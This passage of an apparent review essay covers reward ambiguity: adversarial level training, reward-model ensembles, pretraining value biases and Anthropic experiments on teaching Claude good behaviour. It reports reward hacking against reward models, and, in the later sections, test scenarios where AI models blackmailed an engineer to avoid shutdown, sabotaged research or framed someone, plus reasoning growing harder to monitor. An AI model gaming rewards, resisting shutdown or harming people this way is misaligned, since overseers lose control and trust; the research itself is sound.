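The ambiguity that Friedl and colleagues study disappears as soon as one training distribution separates the goals. In practice, separating them isn't enough, because training never finds an exactly optimal policy. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1 and 1% of training levels are distinguishing. A policy that ignores the true goal can be perfect on the other 99%, so its average return is at most 0.01 below the best possible. If training stops anywhere within 0.02 of the best, it may stop at this policy. Theorem 1 generalizes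 this example. If α is no larger than the training error ε, training would accept some policy that, in use, is optimal for the wrong goal and falls short on the true goal by more than βC. Like Lemma 1, the theorem shows only that this can happen, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that they don't model inductive bias.

Their alternative is to train against an adversary that picks the levels. Write G(π, θ) for the regret of a policy π on a level θ, measured by the true goal. The adversary looks for levels with high regret, and the agent tries to make the highest regret as small as possible:

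choose π to minimize max G(π, θ), with the maximum over all levels θ

An agent that ignores the true goal now meets distinguishing levels all the time, so its regret rises from 0.01 to as much as 1. Theorem 2 shows that any policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum also gets within ε of the best possible return in deployment, whatever the mix of levels there. This holds because some policy is best on every level, so the minimum is 0 and a policy within ε of it loses at most ε on any level.

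Lazzati and Metelli's rule for hedging has almost the same form, but it takes the maximum over reward functions that might be true. Here the reward function is known and the maximum is over situations. The agent gets more practice in situations where the goals differ, but it doesn't hedge or become unsure of its own goal.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three maze games. In the first, the agent had to find cheese that was usually in the top left corner, and in the second, cheese that was usually on a dish. The third was a version of keys and chests, with 3 keys and 10 chests in ordinary levels and 10 keys and 3 chests in distinguishing levels. In the first and third games, training on a fixed mix of levels failed unless about 10% of them were distinguishing levels. In the second, the threshold was about 1%.

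The regret-based methods generally coped with rarer levels. In the corner game, every version still worked at 1%, and some did below that. The strongest version edited stored levels to make new ones and used a program that calculated the exact best score for each level. It worked well in all three games at every positive share tested, down to 1 level in 100,000. Designers rarely have such a program, and when this version had to estimate the best score from the agent's own attempts, it did worse than ordinary training on keys and chests, because the agent seldom got a high score by chance in levels with few chests.

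If no training level is distinguishing, the adversary has to create one by editing levels, which further experiments showed can work. The method also relies on the designers' reward function being right in these rare levels. An adversary could discover that the delivery robot performs badly on ice, but only if the simulator includes ice and somebody has already given ice the right value. If nobody has, the method can't reduce the ambiguity.

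### Asking a mentor without knowing what to ask about

If the designers can't train the agent on situations that distinguish the intended goal from others, the agent might at least notice those situations and ask for help. Plaut reported that the usual methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs did no better in CoinRun than asking at random. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, including Plaut, investigated why in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024).

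The researchers trained one agent with the coin at the end of the level and a second, the expert, with the coin in random places. The first agent then played 1,000 levels with moved coins and could let the expert choose its next action. In one set of tests, it asked the expert for help when its choice of action was uncertain, which the researchers measured in five ways. The agent always did better with this help than without it. But it mostly asked when it reached the far wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when it met the coin in the middle of the level.

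This makes sense for an agent with a single goal. It is unsure what to do at the wall, because the level normally ends there but this time doesn't, and it is not unsure at the coin, because the coin plays no part in its goal. Uncertainty about the next action is therefore a poor substitute for uncertainty about the reward. An agent that asked for help at random did significantly better, probably because it sometimes asked early enough for the expert to steer it to the coin.

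Trinh and colleagues also tried a program that flags unusual images. It did better when it worked from the agent's internal representation of the scene than from the raw picture, but still only about as well as asking the expert at random. To see what was possible, they trained two controllers on the test levels to decide when to hand over to the expert. The controller that saw the raw picture asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The controller that saw only the agent's internal representation asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was visible and 13.4% when it wasn't, mainly near ledges, where many of the coins were.

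Both controllers did very well, but the second seems to have done so without information about where the coin was. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state probably doesn't represent the coin, since nothing in training required it to. If so, the information about what was ambiguous is already missing when the agent meets the new situation, so no method that relies on that internal state can make the agent ask about the coin at the right moment.

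### Keeping more than one goal

Another approach is to make the learner keep several explanations of its data. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, did this for classifiers, programs that sort images or text into categories. Suppose every cow in the training pictures stands on grass and every camel stands on sand. A classifier could succeed by using either the animal or the background, and most would learn to use whichever is simpler.

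Lee and colleagues train one network with two or more outputs, called heads. Every head has to label the training pictures correctly. The heads also see unlabeled pictures from the new setting, including cows on sand, and training penalizes the mutual information between their answers ŷ₁ and ŷ₂:

I = Σ p(ŷ₁, ŷ₂) log [p(ŷ₁, ŷ₂) / (p(ŷ₁) p(ŷ₂))]

I is 0 when one head's answer doesn't help predict the other's. Rewarding simple disagreement wouldn't work, because a head that always gave the opposite answer would be using the same feature. With the penalty, one head tends to use the animal and the other the background. A person can then label a few of the pictures on which the heads disagree most, and the network keeps the head that gets them right. In some tests, one label was enough to choose the head.

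One experiment used photographs of water birds and land birds. In training, every water bird appeared on a water background and every land bird on a land background. The score was a method's accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handled worst. Two networks trained independently reached 34.8%, and using labels to pick the better of the two raised this only to 36.0%. The new method reached 82.4%.

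The poor result for independent networks also matters for the digit experiments, which relied on 2,000 networks disagreeing about unfamiliar images. Random starting points produced enough disagreement in those experiments, but if one explanation is much simpler than the others, all the networks may learn it. An agent that used them to judge its uncertainty would then be confident and wrong. To prevent this, designers have to build in the disagreement, as Lee and colleagues did.

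Armstrong and colleagues applied a similar idea to CoinRun, using a proprietary algorithm. Their agent first trained on levels with the coin at the end. It then explored 50 levels where the coin was elsewhere, receiving no rewards and recording what it saw in the first 50 steps of each. From this the algorithm produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the end and one for getting the coin.

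| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right at random | 55.5% |
| Ordinary training | 59.1% |
| Maximizes the average of both candidates | 65.4% |
| Pursues the candidate a person picked | 71.7% |

The agent in the third row stays unsure which goal is right and averages over both. Averaging did not help the delivery robot at the ice, but it helps here because the two goals are mostly compatible, so the agent can try to achieve both. In the last row, a person looks at two pictures, each showing typical success under one of the candidate goals, and picks the right one. That single answer helped about as much as keeping both goals, and it also resolved the ambiguity.

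Even the best of these agents missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels. Both methods also need unlabeled examples from the new setting before they can separate the explanations. Pictures of icy streets might be enough for the delivery robot, but designers who hadn't thought of ice would have no reason to collect them.

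## Evidence from language models

Developers of language models already use people's choices between answers to learn rewards on a large scale. Training on these rewards leads the models to produce answers unlike any that people compared, so ambiguity in the learned reward can matter even if nothing else changes.

### From comparisons to a reward

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. Developers then train a reward model, a neural network that gives each answer a score, to predict these choices. They usually assume Boltzmann rationality with β = 1, so the probability that a person prefers answer y₂ to answer y₁ for a prompt x is

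P(y₂ preferred | x) = σ(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁))

where r is the score and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). People should choose an answer that leads by 1 point about 73% of the time.

Developers can use the reward model in two ways. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n answers and the user gets the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself, to maximize

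E[r(x, y)] − λ KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the language model before this training and π is the model during it. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their outputs, and λ sets how heavily the training penalizes that divergence.

The delivery robot came across ice by chance, but training pushes a language model toward answers that score well, including any that the reward model overrates. The penalty keeps the language model close to where it started but doesn't correct the reward model's errors.

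### Agreement on familiar answers

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how much the training data leave undetermined in a reward model. At each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, they pretrained five language models to predict text. The five differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of text. For each of three tasks, they then trained five reward models from each pretrained model, again with different seeds, for a total of 25 per size. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing summaries faithful to their source.

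The 25 largest reward models performed almost equally well on data like their training data. Their average accuracies on the three tasks were 71.4%, 69.2% and 91.3%, with standard deviations of at most 0.8 percentage points. A developer who saw only these figures would have no reason to prefer one model to another.

The reward models disagreed much more when selecting the best of several new answers. In the first two tasks, two reward models from different pretraining runs chose different winners from 16 answers more than half the time, at every size. When one reward model chose a winner, others from the same pretraining run rated that answer more highly than reward models from other runs did. Models that share a pretraining run therefore seem to share some of their errors.

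As reinforcement learning changed the language model, pairs of reward models disagreed more about how to rank its answers, especially when the penalty was small. Some of this disagreement may come from a shortage of data rather than permanent ambiguity. But collecting more comparisons of ordinary answers may not much reduce disagreement about the unusual answers that training produces.

### Combining reward models

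A developer can combine several reward models into an ensemble if they make different mistakes. The developer first has to account for the arbitrary constant that each model can add to all its scores for a prompt.

Suppose one reward model scores two answers at 1 and 2, and another scores them at 2 and 1 but subtracts 10 from each, giving −8 and −9. If the ensemble takes the minimum score for each answer, that score always comes from the second model. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a small training penalty that pulled the sum of the scores in each pair toward zero.

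In an invented example with five reward models, one model greatly overrates an off-topic answer, and all five slightly overrate an answer needlessly written as a list. An ensemble can correct the first error but not the second, because all five models share it.

| Answer | First model | Each of the other four | Average | Minimum | Average minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
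| Off-topic answer | 4 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Needless list | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The first model alone would choose the off-topic answer. All three ensemble rules rank that answer below the good one, but they choose the list. The five models agree about the list because they share the same error, so the ensemble gives no sign of uncertainty about it.

The experiments showed both effects. For the Reddit summaries, Eisenstein and colleagues used best-of-n selection and measured how often a larger reward model scored the selected summary higher than one from the original language model. Summaries selected with a single reward model won 85.3% of these comparisons on average. The figure was 87.3% for an ensemble of five reward models from one pretraining run and 90% for an ensemble of five from different runs.

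Those two ensembles averaged the scores. Averaging usually matched or nearly matched the best rule, and taking the minimum was worse overall, although the more cautious rules had a slight advantage with smaller models on the Reddit task. An average can estimate the reward better than any one of the scores behind it, because the errors of individual models partly cancel. That is why the ensemble improves the answers, even though averaging made the delivery robot ignore its doubts about ice. The ensemble's success is therefore not evidence that hedging against the worst case works.

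Reinforcement learning was a harder test because it changed the language model's answers much more than best-of-n selection did. In some runs, the larger reward model's scores fell while the score being maximized in training kept rising. This is known as reward hacking, where a model scores highly by exploiting errors in the reward. It happened most with single reward models and least with ensembles of reward models from different pretraining runs. The larger reward model may have missed some cases because it was trained on the same comparisons. Evaluation with a separate language model that wasn't trained on those comparisons also favored the ensembles, but showed more reward hacking.

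### Errors that every model shares

Eisenstein and colleagues also looked for unwanted behaviors that the ensembles failed to prevent. In the assistant task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the comparison data were lists. After reinforcement learning, the share of lists rose to roughly 50% for three of the five individual reward models and for the ensemble that contained them. Nothing obvious in the data favored lists, so the preference seems to come from how the reward models generalized.

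Training had different effects on the other tasks. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the posts. Training for faithfulness to the source produced short summaries that left out numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong.

Ensembles tend to detect uncertainty about borderline cases and underestimate it far from their training data. Reinforcement learning can push a language model into regions where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way. In the digit experiments, the networks' shared bias made asking for help look safe, which happened to match what people would want. In the language model experiments, the shared bias favored lists and padding. Taking the worst score in the ensemble can't correct this bias, because no reward model scores the padded or list-filled answers badly.

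### What pretraining contributes

Reward models can also share a bias because they started from the same language model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models built on Llama or Gemma, two families of language models. They had each reward model score every entry in its vocabulary as a one-word answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is.

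Some of the same researchers had earlier examined two reward models, one based on Llama and one on Gemma, that one developer had trained on the same comparisons. The Llama-based model scored variations of "Freedom" highest, and the Gemma-based model scored variations of "Love" highest. The larger study used 54 versions of the questions and found the same pattern. Llama-based models tended to favor words about individual success, and Gemma-based models favored words about relationships. On average, the ten highest-scoring entries for the Gemma-based models included five relationship words and no words about individual success, compared with 3.67 and 2.33 for the Llama-based models.

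The original language models already differed in this way. To show this, Christian and colleagues worked out what reward function would turn one language model, π₁, into another, π₂:

r(x, y) = c(x) + β log [π₂(y | x) / π₁(y | x)]

Here c(x) is again an arbitrary constant for each prompt. They also weighted the log ratio by how likely the two models were to give each answer, so that words neither was likely to use didn't dominate. With Gemma as π₁ and Llama as π₂, "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of models from the two families. The gap generally grew with model size.

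They then trained their own reward models from small versions of Llama and Gemma, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed early in training and then stopped narrowing. Closing most of the gap took about 100,000 comparisons or more. Reward models built on Qwen, a third family, favored relationship words even more strongly than Gemma's did, and they still differed from both others after 100,000 comparisons.

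More comparisons narrowed the gap between Llama and Gemma, so a shortage of data caused at least part of it. These experiments can't establish whether enough comparisons would close the gap with Qwen. Christian and colleagues also found a large gap between Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. But those researchers used a method designed to preserve some of the original language model's abilities, and it may have preserved the model's preferences too.

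A developer who trains several reward models from Llama could find that they agree about freedom and take this as evidence of what people want. Adding reward models built on Gemma would reveal a disagreement, but not a bias that both families had learned from similar text.

### Reward models that report their uncertainty

More recent work tries to make reward models estimate how reliable their scores are. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reviews earlier methods, including penalizing uncertain scores and Bayesian dropout, which switches off random parts of a network to see how much its output varies. It then builds uncertainty about the reward into the language model's training.

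*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) modifies a popular training method that compares each answer's score with the scores of other answers to the same prompt. The usual version treats all scores as equally reliable, so a badly overrated answer can have a large effect on the language model. The new version adjusts each answer's influence according to the uncertainty of its score. It estimates that uncertainty with conformal prediction, which uses past errors on separate data to set the width of a prediction's error range. On three preference datasets, the new version made the reward model's uncertainty estimates more accurate and reduced reward hacking.

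The standard guarantee for conformal prediction holds only if new cases resemble the data used to set the error ranges. Reinforcement learning changes the language model's answers, which makes them less like that data. The method may still help in practice, as it did in these experiments, but the guarantee doesn't cover the unusual answers that cause the most concern.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) presents a method that discounts rewards when there is large disagreement either among the models in an ensemble or among the people who supply the ratings. With 10% to 30% noise in the ratings, the method kept safety violations near zero, while other methods got steadily worse as the noise increased. The models may come to agree with more data, but people may go on disagreeing because they want different things. Neither group shows disagreement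 when all its members make the same mistake.

Developers also need to know which uncertainty estimates are good. *RewardUQ* (2026) provides a common procedure for comparing them and a measure that takes account of both accuracy and uncertainty. It deliberately leaves out the later training of a language model, because other features of that training could obscure the quality of the estimates. It also describes the theory behind a reward model's uncertainty as under-explored. By 2026, researchers had methods that reduced reward hacking in experiments, but no general way to detect errors that all the available models share.

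Most of these methods make the training process more careful, which doesn't necessarily make the finished assistant careful. With best-of-n selection, the system still runs the reward models when people use it, and can reject an answer if their scores for it differ too much. After reinforcement learning, a developer can release the language model without the reward models, in which case any caution has to come from what the assistant learned.

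### Guidance for when instructions run out

Developers can also write down what an assistant should do when its goal is unclear, and train it to do that. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, updates the company's public guidance on how its models should behave. OpenAI wants its models to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly cover, while remaining faithful to people's intentions and open to oversight. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on using conversations, memories and other context as evidence of what people want.

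Under some of the guidance, a model would act like an agent that is uncertain about its reward. As Mowshowitz explains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), a model that gets an ambiguous request should hedge by covering the possible meanings if it can, and should ask for clarification when necessary or offer a safer alternative. It should also check with people if it thinks they might not endorse their own request on reflection.

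But the guidance doesn't make this behavior depend on how much the model still has to learn. If someone asks an assistant to send an angry email that it is almost certain they will regret, the assistant can raise the concern, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of their eventual decision as a decision they have already made. An agent that defers only to get information would have little reason to leave the choice to the sender once it could predict the answer. The Spec also requires models to support correction and shutdown. These rules for deferring to people resemble those in the proposals for agents that defer without being uncertain about the reward.

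Under another rule, models should treat the side effects of their actions as real, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test, unless they are explicitly instructed otherwise. The rule is meant to prevent the real damage a model could do if it were careless because it wrongly thought it was in a simulation. Being needlessly careful in an actual simulation may lose little. A model can follow the rule without calculating the probability that its situation is real.

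Written guidance can be ambiguous too. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and so don't show what a model should do in hard cases. Such an example fits several readings of a principle, just as a CoinRun level with the coin at the end fits several goals. According to the Chinese news report *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (凤凰网, 2026), OpenAI also acknowledges that its current models don't fully follow the new Spec and is exploring training methods to help them absorb its principles.

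### How far the training carries

In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, studied how well such training carries over to unfamiliar situations. In earlier tests using fictional dilemmas, AI models from several companies had sometimes misbehaved, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The new experiments used three kinds of test, in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

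The researchers considered whether Anthropic's training had accidentally rewarded this behavior, but concluded that the main cause was a gap in the training. Most of the safety training for Claude 4 consisted of ordinary chats, without the tools that the model had in the tests. They think a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, including stories about badly behaved AIs, where safety training gives too little coverage. If so, inductive bias filled in what the later training left open, much as it did for the agents in goal misgeneralization experiments.

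The experiments on Claude Sonnet 4 compared several training datasets and measured their size in tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes.

| Training data | Approximate size | Rate of misbehavior in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with better reasoning in the answers | 30 million tokens | 3% |
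| A larger set of these | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | 1% or less |

The second row is surprising because every example showed an AI declining an opportunity very similar to those in the tests. Examples that showed only good behavior had little effect, while those that also explained the reasons for it worked much better.

In the advice data, the user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice, so these data resembled the tests less than the other sets did. A model trained on them also did best on a broader set of automated checks. Training on scenarios like the tests lowered the rate of misbehavior in the tests but not in these checks. A developer who used only such scenarios could therefore end up with a model that passes the tests but still misbehaves almost as much in other situations.

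Other kinds of text helped too. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on stories about AIs that behave well and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Training on a large set of these texts reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the stories did not need to be about blackmail. In separate experiments, the benefits of training on the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning.

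These results show that some trained values can carry over to very different situations, but they don't show how far. The experiments mostly used Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and the tests covered a limited number of situations. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside neural networks, gave a less encouraging account in December 2026. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

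### Cautious behavior and reward uncertainty

An assistant may ask questions, admit doubt or accept a shutdown because its developers trained it to. In Anthropic's experiments, for example, researchers gave Claude extra instructions to produce the training answers in the table's third row. The most effective instructions were to acknowledge its uncertainty about the right course of action, argue openly against rules it found unjust, and leave the final decision to people. The researchers then removed these instructions and trained a model on the answers. A model trained this way may express uncertainty and defer to people without calculating probabilities for several possible rewards.

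A model can also defer without expressing any uncertainty. After training on the advice data, one model considered how to respond to its planned shutdown. It listed five options, including blackmail, and decided that complying was clearly right because the company's leaders had legitimate authority and had approved the decision. It didn't suggest that it was unsure what they wanted.

In another test, Kutasov and colleagues changed only the name of the AI in the scenario. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI had a different name. If its good behavior had come from uncertainty about what people wanted, changing the name should have made little difference, unless the model treated the name as evidence of what they wanted. The result fits the researchers' view that the safety training had become attached to the character of Claude.

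Researchers could look for behavior that a simple rule wouldn't produce. The delivery robot that asks in order to learn stops asking an owner whose answers are no better than a coin toss, but a robot that always asks before crossing ice keeps asking. If an assistant asked only when an answer could improve its decision, that would be better evidence of something like reward uncertainty. It wouldn't be proof, because the assistant might have learned from its training examples which questions tend to earn high scores. Both explanations could predict the same behavior in every test.

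Reading a model's written reasoning may not settle the matter either. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Partly for this reason, Anthropic's interpretability team is working on methods that inspect a model's internal activity. To find reward uncertainty in that activity, researchers would need to identify signals that represent several possible goals, then show that altering them changes when the model asks for help or holds back.
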